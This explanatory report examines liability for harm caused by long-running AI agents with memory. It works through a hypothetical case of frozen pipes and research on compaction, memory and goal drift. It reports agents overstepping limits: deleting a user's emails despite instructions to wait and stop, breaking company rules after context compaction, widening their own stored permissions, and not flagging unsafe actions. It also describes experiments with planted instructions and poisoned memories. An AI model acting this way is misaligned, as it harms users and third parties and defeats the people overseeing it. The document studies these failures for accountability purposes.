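# Assigning responsibility for harm that builds up over a long AI agent session

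## What makes harm from a long agent session hard to pin on anyone?

An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email, payments or code. Some agents now work for weeks and keep notes on what they have learned. When such an agent harms someone, the company that trained the model, the company that supplied the agent and the person who gave it the job may all have had a part in it. It is often unclear which of them deserves blame and which has to pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability law, especially for model developers. The question is pressing in the United States because the White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue.

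### Agents, context and memory

An AI agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as LLMs "autonomously using tools in a loop". Software gives the model a text, called the context, and the model writes a next step, such as a web search or an email to send. The software carries out the step, adds the result to the context and gives it all back to the model. The context includes instructions, earlier messages, tool results and recalled notes. Only the context and what the model retains from training can affect which step it chooses.

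A model's context has a maximum size, and the model recalls its contents less accurately as it fills. For long tasks, engineers mainly deal with this through compaction or persistent memory. In compaction, the model summarises the conversation so far, and the agent starts again from the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also keeps the five files it opened most recently. Persistent memory consists of notes or files that an agent writes and reads again in later sessions. Both methods leave some information out. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". Harvard Agentic Science, a guide on a Harvard physics site, says that compaction mid-task can make the agent lose track of preferences the user set earlier.

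This kind of memory is now common. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks in commercial agents, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among the products that have it, and only Mistral's product on that list leaves it off by default. Agents store some entries because a user asked them to and others without being asked, and some of what they store unasked may be hidden from the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read and edit what Claude remembers, and chats and agent tasks now share the same memory. A remark in a chat in March can therefore affect a task the agent does in May.

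An agent that works for weeks usually does so in separate stretches. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that sleep most of the time. When a message or a timer wakes the agent, it works for a stretch (a "run"), saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic uses "session" for the transcript of messages and tool calls in which a run takes place. A wider unit is more useful for assigning responsibility, so in this report a "long session" means days or weeks in which an agent keeps working with what it has accumulated, whether in one run or in many linked ones.

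### From one prompt to many weeks

Harm from a single prompt can be traced through a few steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a user who asks a model to draft an email. The user writes the prompt, the model produces the text, and the user decides whether to send it. If the email libels a colleague, the sender is easy to identify.

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the record is short. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written code telling it to say so (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). But a critic of MyCity could at least compare the question with the wrong answer.

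Responsibility is harder to assign when the user asks for a result instead of a text. In Yao's next example, a user tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and buy the ticket, all without asking again. At any of these steps, it may depart from what the user meant, what the developer expected, or both.

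*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that designers can't check safety one task at a time when an agent carries its memory from task to task, because an old record can steer, or even authorise, the next action. That check works for an agent that resets after every task, which is well behaved if the prompt is clean and the user has authorised the tool calls. In an agent with memory, a stored preference may silently fill in the settings of a tool call. A saved login may keep opening an account after the user meant it to lapse. A summary from months ago may override fresh evidence just because the agent's search ranks it higher. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how a single exchange can keep influencing behaviour long after its original context has disappeared.

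An agent's memory is separate from its permissions, though one file can hold both. An agent may remember that its user likes cool rooms without having permission to adjust the thermostat. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) treats lasting permission as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because an agent that keeps a permission can use it after the need for it has passed. The paper also finds much stronger public evidence about agents that finish bounded tasks than about agents that manage obligations over weeks or months. Companies are nonetheless building agents for these longer jobs. Researchers have begun to study drift, in which an agent's behaviour gradually moves away from what its user intended without new instructions or retraining.

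### The parties, and what statutes call them

Four parties recur in these disputes. The developer trains the underlying model. The vendor builds the model into an agent product and supplies it. The user, a person or a firm, starts the agent and gives it instructions. The third party is harmed by the agent but neither built nor used it. One company can be both developer and vendor, as Anthropic is for Claude Code. There can also be more than four parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model, and raises the question of who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model that anyone may copy.

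These are everyday descriptions. Statutes define their own terms, and the same word can mean different things in different laws. "Deployer" is the most confusing. In the usual account of AI liability, which Srinivasan (2026) summarises, a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it, so the deployer is roughly the vendor. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). A property firm that uses an agent in its business is therefore a deployer, but a tenant who uses the same agent to run a household is not. Colorado's law on automated decision-making defines a deployer as someone who does business in the state and deploys the particular technology that the law covers, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

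In the AI Act, "provider" covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The developer and the vendor can both be providers at once. The Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for someone who integrates a model into a system, which is usually the vendor. "Manufacturer" is a term from product liability law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also counts a company as a manufacturer if it only puts its name on a product someone else made.

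### Blame, liability and the duty to give an account

Responsibility can mean blame, liability or a duty to give an account. Blame is moral responsibility for a wrong, and it depends on what a person knew, intended or neglected. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty. A duty to give an account means having to explain what happened and answer questions about it.

Blame, liability and accountability can apply separately. Under vicarious liability, an employer can owe compensation for what an employee did on the job without having done anything wrong. A passer-by who sees water running out from under a neighbour's door and walks on may deserve some blame, but will generally owe nothing under English and American law. And a company may have to account for itself long before anyone knows whether it is liable. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for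 sharing AI models, in July 2026, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident, Axios reports, although no court had found the company at fault.

Liability for accidents mostly takes one of two forms. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The person suing must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take care, breached it, and so caused a loss that the law recognises. UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, lists these four elements as "duty, breach, cause, and damage". Courts have counted anywhere from two elements to five. Those who prefer five split causation in two, because it covers both whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether it is too remote from the careless act to count. LibreTexts' *Negligence* keeps four and requires the breach to be both the actual and the "proximate"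 cause of the harm, where "proximate" means close enough to count.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts usually apply it to defective products and judge services by negligence. Software has features of both products and services. Courts have not settled which standard applies to AI agents, and a lot of money is at stake. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Some have already sued over harm they attribute to chatbots.

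### The heating case

In a hypothetical case, a building manager uses an agent to look after a block of rented flats. A vendor built the agent on a developer's model. The manager has told the agent to always ask before making any change that affects tenants.

- Day 9: the manager tells the agent that small thermostat changes need no approval.
- Day 20: the agent's memory now holds five notes to that effect. One of them is a summary that reads "no confirmation needed for heating changes".
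- Day 34: the agent's weekly report lists an unapproved heating shut-off in an empty flat. The manager does not react.
- Day 41: the vendor learns that its agents' memories over-generalise permissions, so that a narrow permission turns into a broad one. It postpones a fix.
- Day 52: the agent turns off the heating of a tenant who is away. The pipes freeze and burst, and the tenant loses €40,000 of belongings.

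The tenant is a third party who did nothing except go away, and somebody ought to answer for the €40,000. But the case has no clear moment at which things went wrong, which is what most people would look for first. On day 9 the manager gave a sensible permission. Nobody told the agent that it could shut off the heating in a tenant's flat, and the original instruction to ask still stood. But the wording of a note changed from "small thermostat changes" to "heating changes", which covers a complete shut-off. Yao describes the general pattern, in which the user has not fully chosen the harmful path and the developer has not specifically foreseen it.

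Several parties also contributed to the harm, and each can blame another. The manager loosened the rule and let a warning pass. The vendor knew about the fault for eleven days without fixing it. The developer trained the model that wrote the careless summary. The European policy institute interface counts this "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody's share looks decisive, among the obstacles to allocating responsibility for agents. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot defend a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That stops all three from blaming the agent, but it does not settle how much of the €40,000 each of them should bear.

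The change was also slow, and nobody noticed it in the forty-three days between the manager's remark and the flood. The best chance to catch the problem was one line in a weekly report, about a shut-off that did no damage in an empty flat. Arguably, the shut-off broke no rule, since there was no tenant to affect. Harvard Agentic Science advises opening a fresh session for each task, because short sessions are easier to review and less likely to drift. This is good advice for a programming job, but a building needs looking after all winter, and an agent that forgot the building every evening would be of little use to its manager.

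The remaining evidence is a long record that the agent partly wrote itself. A full interaction log would hold 52 days of time-stamped instructions, outputs, tool calls, approvals and memory changes. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, expects that no human will easily reconstruct the chain of decisions when one agent spreads its work over thousands of others. The heating case has only one agent, but its memory is still weak evidence. "Memory is a curated note, not a transcript," Anthropic tells users of Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channel, where anyone in the channel can add to the memory or correct it. A court that wants to know what the manager permitted on day 9 may find the manager's own sentence in the log, but if the log is incomplete, it may find only the five notes in which the agent paraphrased it.

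## How can an agent turn harmful when nobody tells it to?

In the heating case, a permission for small thermostat changes grew into one for heating changes of any size. Nobody had attacked the agent or retrained its model, so the change had to come from its context, which changes constantly over a long session. Conditions drop out of summaries, notes become broader than what the user said, and old material turns up in unrelated tasks. Instructions lose some of their effect as other text accumulates, and models tend to continue patterns already in the context. Researchers have tested all of these mechanisms, mostly since early 2026.

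### Lost conditions

In the best-known real case, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer. Fortune (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one, the agent started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explains that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Fortune writes that the agent deleted the whole inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

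Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of those sessions it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

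Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the condition. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the condition was missing, compared with 2 of the 25 where it remained. Repeating the condition straight after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as lose the condition. In one session, the summary had turned "suggest deletions" into deleting promotional emails and spam.

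The inbox result fits a wider pattern. Wang and colleagues tested several compaction methods on three kinds of work and found that summaries kept 17% of such conditions on average. Compaction is meant to let the agent continue working, so summaries favour goals, progress and next steps. A condition like "ask first" governs how the agent does the job, and the job looks complete without it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar test with company rules. Agents built on seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, no agent broke it. After a single compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes. Three other models checked 81 of these episodes to see whether the compaction summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the episodes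 where it was missing from the summary and in none where it was still there.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own house rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing someone's social security number, which models have learned in training. The building manager's instruction to ask before any change that affects tenants is a house rule, so a model would not learn it from general training.

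The vendor usually decides where to keep standing rules and how to summarise the session, and Chen found that both choices affect the risk. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the software leaves intact, but they rose by 50 points when the same rule was an ordinary user instruction and by 45 when it was a memory entry. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it. Agents using the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when GLM had written the summary and in 53% when a DeepSeek model had. Chen's compaction was harsh, though, and in a separate test violations fell from 28% to 7% when the summary could run to 300 words instead of 15.

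### Permissions that grow

Lost text can't fully explain the heating case. The manager's instruction to ask was still there on day 52, but by then there was also a broader permission. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that legitimate stored content becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, with more authority or over a wider range than was valid at first. They argue that a shortcut working once is evidence that it was useful but doesn't give the agent permission to use it elsewhere.

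In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversation can produce such changes. They had a model write 70 routine 24-turn conversations, in English and Chinese, in which a user gets everyday help from an assistant. They then made four more versions of each conversation, each with one planted instruction, for example in a fake tool result, so only 70 of the 350 settings were purely routine. They ran each setting three times on OpenClaw with each of four models and reset the agent's memory after every run.

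They then compared the agent's files before and after. They gave each changed file three scores from 0 to 3, for how far the edits weakened the need for confirmation, widened the use of tools and encouraged the agent to act alone. They averaged the three scores, multiplied the average by a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and added up the results for all the files. The main memory file has a weight of 3, so it contributes 3 points if its edits score 3 on confirmation and 0 on the other two, and 9 points if they score 3 on all three.

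| Model | Routine conversations | Four versions with a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03 to 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03 to 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73 to 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66 to 4.96 |

For every model, at least one planted version scored lower than the routine conversations. Each planted version is a routine conversation plus one item added by an attacker, so most of its score probably comes from the routine part.

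The absolute numbers should be treated with more caution, because Xu and colleagues built the conversations around patterns such as "confirmation erosion" rather than sampling normal use. When they started from 50 real chats taken from public collections, the scores were lower, though still above zero. The score also counted many edits that human annotators considered minor. And it measures what an agent writes down, not what it does. A note reading "no confirmation needed for heating changes" causes harm only if the agent acts on it, for example by turning off somebody's heating without asking.

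Summaries can produce such notes by merging facts that were accurate separately. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Remembering More, Risking More*. One email granted an employee £15,000 in severance pay, and another granted a colleague £25,000. The agent's summary gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure in neither email. The five notes in the heating case could have merged in much the same way.

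Approval can then strengthen a bad habit. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory that mixed sound and misleading records. The agents then did three rounds of related tasks, with each answer stored as a new memory. In some runs, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. With this feedback, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely on tasks such as handling email in 73.5% of cases in the first round and 94.0% in the third. Without it, the figure rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The starting rates are high because the researchers had planted the misleading records. The feedback is plausible, since many people thank an assistant for quick work and complain when it keeps asking questions.

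### Old content in the wrong setting

A large memory does not fit into the context, so the agent's software usually searches it for notes that resemble the current request. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a note should be used. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an AI assistant in a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant uses the first patient's records in its reply. Storing the notes and searching for diabetes were both reasonable.

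It is harder to show that memory makes an agent less safe over time, because a rising count of violations is not enough. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an agent with memory and an agent without it the same 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The count rose steadily for the agent with memory, but it also rose for the other agent. A running total can never fall, and Enron's staff sent more emails on more sensitive subjects as the company approached collapse, which gave any agent more chances to go wrong. The useful finding was that the agent with memory committed more violations than the one without.

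In their main experiment, the researchers removed the problem by keeping the questions fixed. They saved a copy of the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 messages, without letting it store its answers. They also gave each message to the same model with no memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory gave an unsafe answer, the agent without memory gave a safe one, and the unsafe content matched something in the stored notes. Lawyers may want to use this method to prove causation because the memory-free run shows what the model would have done anyway.

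The researchers tried eight memory designs in two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. In designs that search widely and keep notes for a long time, memory caused violations in a growing share of test messages as it filled, reaching 30% to 50%. The rate mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in a design that favours recent exchanges. On the Enron emails the rates were lower, at 5% to 15%, but also rose as the memory grew. Shuffling the past interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove it. The main cause was how much the agent had stored, so there may be no single interaction at which it went wrong.

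These percentages do not measure how often office agents misbehave, because the researchers chose test messages that had already caused a violation in a trial run. Violation rates were lower for randomly chosen messages but showed the same upward trend. The model that judged the answers was also too strict. In an audit, a human confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the model had attributed to memory, but found none that it had missed.

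Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that this strictness inflates the rates equally at every memory size, so the rise is real. That seems right for most of the errors, but perhaps not for the cases where the judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's, because an agent with a bigger memory has more of that data to bring up.

### Crowded-out instructions

An instruction can lose its effect even while it stays in the context word for word. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models increasingly break prohibitions as a conversation gets longer, but keep following instructions to do something. The paper attributes this mainly to dilution. A model weighs the parts of its context against one another as it writes, so by turn 25, a prohibition from turn 2 is weighed against 23 turns of other text.

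The difference may have another cause. If a user wants a summary at the end of every reply, each reply gives the model a fresh example to copy. Obeying a prohibition leaves no such example, because it means not doing something. The study could not tell how much this copying helps the model keep following positive instructions. Whatever the cause, prohibitions such as "change nothing that affects tenants without asking" are the vulnerable kind of instruction. On most winter days, an agent that obeys this one produces no sign of having done so.

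Al-Tawaha and colleagues looked for crowding in agents that work on a developer's computer. Each agent had a note describing a routine job, such as checking that a service was running, and following the note carelessly would expose passwords. The researchers kept the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer conversations to the agent's memory. Exposures became more frequent in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached 10% of 20 test jobs on OpenClaw and 30% on a similar platform called SecLaw. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

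The volume of the added conversations may not be the only cause, because they were full of talk about configurations and services, which could make passwords look like ordinary working material. Length alone does not always matter, either. Chen found that GLM-5.1 obeyed a rule every time in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, although that is short by current standards.

### Patterns that continue

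A language model continues text, so the earlier steps in its context also serve as examples. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a trading simulation that Rauno Arike and others introduced in May 2025. An agent manages an imaginary hedge fund and is told to maximise profit, while emails and news reports press it to favour companies with low emissions. The drift score is 0 when all the money is in stocks that fit the agent's goal and 1 when none of it is.

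Under this pressure, GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted over 30 steps, while the more recent models showed practically no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the recent models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting the fund back to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered. In a longer test, where the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to profit, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

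An agent can also continue its earlier behavior after its instructions change. In another test, a model traded for profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system message to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept trading for profit. A user who changes an instruction halfway through a long session therefore can't be sure that the agent will follow the new one. If a vendor installs a better model but keeps the old context, the new model may continue some of the old model's habits.

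The effect depends heavily on the task. Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover test in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to put insured patients first and came under pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier to get right than managing a portfolio. They used only ten runs per trading experiment and five per hospital experiment, and the results often varied between runs.

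### Does drift keep growing?

Some evidence contradicts the slow, steady slide that the word "drift" suggests. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions of real agent work, mostly programming. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. They tested 23 models on one of the sessions, and 17 moved at least 0.30 points away from their usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might now choose Python.

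Across all 57 sessions, the shift had appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly. The 169 compactions in those sessions hardly changed it. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the shift seems to come from real working material in general rather than from a long build-up. Newer models do not reliably shift less. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

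Ding and colleagues' results provide little evidence about harm, however, because they mostly measured tone and stated preferences. An agent's preference for Python, for example, would not cause a €40,000 loss. The average shift across the 57 sessions was 0.165 points according to the main judge model, but a combined score from two judges was indistinguishable from zero.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case against endless drift. At each turn of a conversation, they compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard for sticking to the user's goal. Their measure of the difference, D, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. They then fitted the change in D from one turn to the next with the line a + bD. If b is negative, a large D tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b.

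It did settle, at about 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, and reminding the model of the user's goal lowered it to 17.6. Reminders also improved the ratings that another model gave to the answers.

This is good evidence that a long conversation does not have to keep getting worse. But the conversations had only about ten turns, the models were open-weight ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and in the more realistic test they played customers, not agents with a job to do. A stable level can also be unsafe. Most importantly, the experiment had no persistent memory. A chat may return to normal after an odd turn, but a note saved on day 20 stays in the file until someone deletes or corrects it. The heating agent's permission widened when it wrote a new note, rather than a little every day, and the loss came when it acted on that note.

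These experiments show that harm can arise in these ways and which conditions make it more likely. None of them measures how often agents cause losses in ordinary use. Many used planted records, harsh compaction or test messages chosen because they cause trouble.

### What was known, and when

The dates of this research matter in negligence cases because courts ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen at the time. A paper published after the accident does little to show what was foreseeable before it.

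| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Arike and others show agents drifting from a goal in long trading simulations |
| October 2025 | Dongre and colleagues find that drift can level off and that reminders reduce it |
| February 2026 | News media report that Yue's agent lost an instruction during compaction |
| March 2026 | Menon and colleagues show recent models continuing a weaker model's drift |
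| April 2026 | Xie and colleagues test how feedback reinforces misleading memories; another paper reports that prohibitions fade in long conversations |
| May 2026 | Al-Tawaha and colleagues measure violations as memory grows; Xu and colleagues show routine chats loosening stored permissions |
| June 2026 | Chen measures how often agents break rules after compaction |
| August 2026 | Wang and colleagues reproduce the inbox failure in 30 of 100 sessions |
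| October 2026 | Chen, Feng and colleagues survey 683 papers on agents that change through use |

If the tenant's pipes had burst in January 2026, a defendant could have argued that published studies showed agents losing sight of a goal, but that none of those listed here had shown everyday remarks turning into standing permissions. The same argument would be much weaker for a burst in January 2027, eight months after Xu and colleagues described almost exactly that process. It might fail even for the earlier date, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise chain of events. The parties would argue over how broadly to describe the harm, because it was foreseeable that an agent would exceed its instructions well before it was foreseeable that one would rewrite a thermostat permission.

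Foreseeability also depends on who the defendant is. A court can expect a developer or a vendor to follow research on its own technology. A building manager might have read about Yue's inbox in the news, but that story was about a lost instruction, so the manager would not have learned from it to look for a permission that had grown. From day 41 onwards, the vendor could foresee the fault without relying on research, because it already knew about the fault from its own product.

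## Why do the people in charge fail to notice slow change?

In the heating case, the manager did not follow up on the one useful line in a weekly report. People in charge of much older automated systems have missed slow errors too. US investigators examined two such failures in detail, one involving a cruise ship that drifted off course for more than a day and the other a missile battery that became less accurate the longer it ran. These cases are useful for understanding what the people around a machine can see while it is going wrong, and who gets blamed afterwards. They are of little help in explaining how an agent goes wrong, because neither system had a memory it could rewrite.

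### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a sandbank near Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear and the sea calm, but the ship was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the position error to a loose cable. The NTSB, which investigates the causes of accidents and does not decide liability, reconstructed the voyage from testimony and the ship's records.

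The cable connecting the GPS antenna to its receiver lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and it came apart within an hour of departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one using the ship's speed and heading. These estimates didn't account for wind or current. The autopilot treated the estimates as GPS positions and steered by them, while an east-north-easterly wind slowly pushed the ship west.

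| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June, 12:00 | The ship leaves Bermuda |
| 12:52 | The receiver loses the satellites, finds them again briefly and loses them for good at about 13:11 |
| 10 June, 19:20 | The chief officer passes a buoy on radar and takes it for the first buoy of the Boston shipping lane; it probably marked a wreck some 15 miles away from that one |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket; the second officer, now on watch, takes no action |
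| 21:45 and 22:00 | The captain asks whether the second officer has seen the next buoy; the officer has not, but says yes |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water straight ahead; the second officer again takes no action |
| 22:25 | The ship runs aground, 33½ hours after the first loss of signal |

The crew skipped several checks that would have revealed the error. Small letters on the receiver's display, "SOL" and "DR", showed that the position no longer came from satellites. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The ship also had Loran-C, a separate positioning system that uses radio signals from land, and after the accident it showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems that afternoon and found them only about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size of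 the error. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm should have been set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the ship, but it was still on its harbour setting of zero. With the right setting, it might have given 40 minutes' warning.

The checks the crew did carry out were no help. At the captain's request, the officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took each position from the faulty receiver. The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two positions were nearly identical, so the alarm would have stayed silent however far the ship drifted.

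Someone who checks an agent by reading its memory can run into the same problem. The heating agent's five notes agreed with one another, but the agent had written all of them. Only the manager's own message from day 9 would have been an independent check.

The NTSB identified four parts of the probable cause: the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them properly, flaws in the design of the equipment and in the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. It also listed weak international standards for training and equipment as contributing factors. It did not say how much each had contributed.

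Even the equipment fault involved several companies. Raytheon, which made the receiver, programmed it to mark its data as invalid whenever it lost the satellites. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, did not program it to read that mark, because its designers expected a receiver without satellites to send blank fields. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to signal that a position came from dead reckoning. The NTSB found that STN Atlas should have made its autopilot read the mark, but also told Raytheon to label such data more clearly. Whoever installed the system never connected the receiver to an external alarm, so the only audible warning was a one-second series of chirps in a chart room behind the officers' usual position.

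A developer and a vendor could leave a similar gap if the developer expects the vendor's software to enforce permissions while the vendor expects the model to ask whenever it is unsure.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the missile. Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), whether software was to blame. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) concluded that a software fault had made the battery search for the Scud in the wrong place.

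The computer tracked a missile by predicting where it would appear next, using its speed and the time of the last radar sighting. An internal clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer cut the number off to fit a 24-bit register and so lost about 0.0000000954 seconds with every tick. The loss over 100 hours was therefore:

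- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

According to GAO, a Scud travels far enough in a third of a second to shift the search area by 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO also gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud either way. Data from Israeli batteries had shown a shift of 20% after 8 hours, or 2.5% per hour. At that rate, the shift reaches 50% after about 20 hours, at which point a Patriot can no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

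The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the search area and said a software change was coming. It did not specify how long that was. Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. The officials had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, which takes a single division. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

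The warning to Patriot crews would have been better if it had included an instruction to restart the system every few hours. A restart reset the clock and took only 60 to 90 seconds. The vendor in the heating case is in much the same position from day 41. If it tells customers that "memories may over-generalise", a building manager will not know what to do. It would be more useful to tell managers to look for notes that waive approval and delete any that go further than what the manager said.

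The Army might have found the error sooner with better records. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders decided against external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, which is how the Army learned of the error.

### Why reliable systems get less attention

The Royal Majesty's officers were experienced, and the NTSB attributed what they missed partly to automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully once it has proved reliable. The ship's GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers may have thought they no longer needed to check it against a second source. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment in which Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people doing several tasks missed more failures in an automated system that had been consistently reliable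 than in one whose reliability varied. STN Atlas's autopilot manual also warned that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest.

The officers had also come to rely on a backup alarm instead of the main display. When the GPS had failed on earlier voyages, the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded, so they took silence to mean that nothing was wrong. The NTSB calls this habit "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

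Checking less is partly a sensible response to good results. Someone who has read thirty accurate weekly reports has a reason to skim the next one. But past reliability is a poor guide once conditions change. Summer Yue's email agent had worked well for weeks until it had to handle a bigger inbox. In the heating case, the manager could learn nothing from the agent's earlier good work about a permission that had since become broader.

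### Is slow change harder to see?

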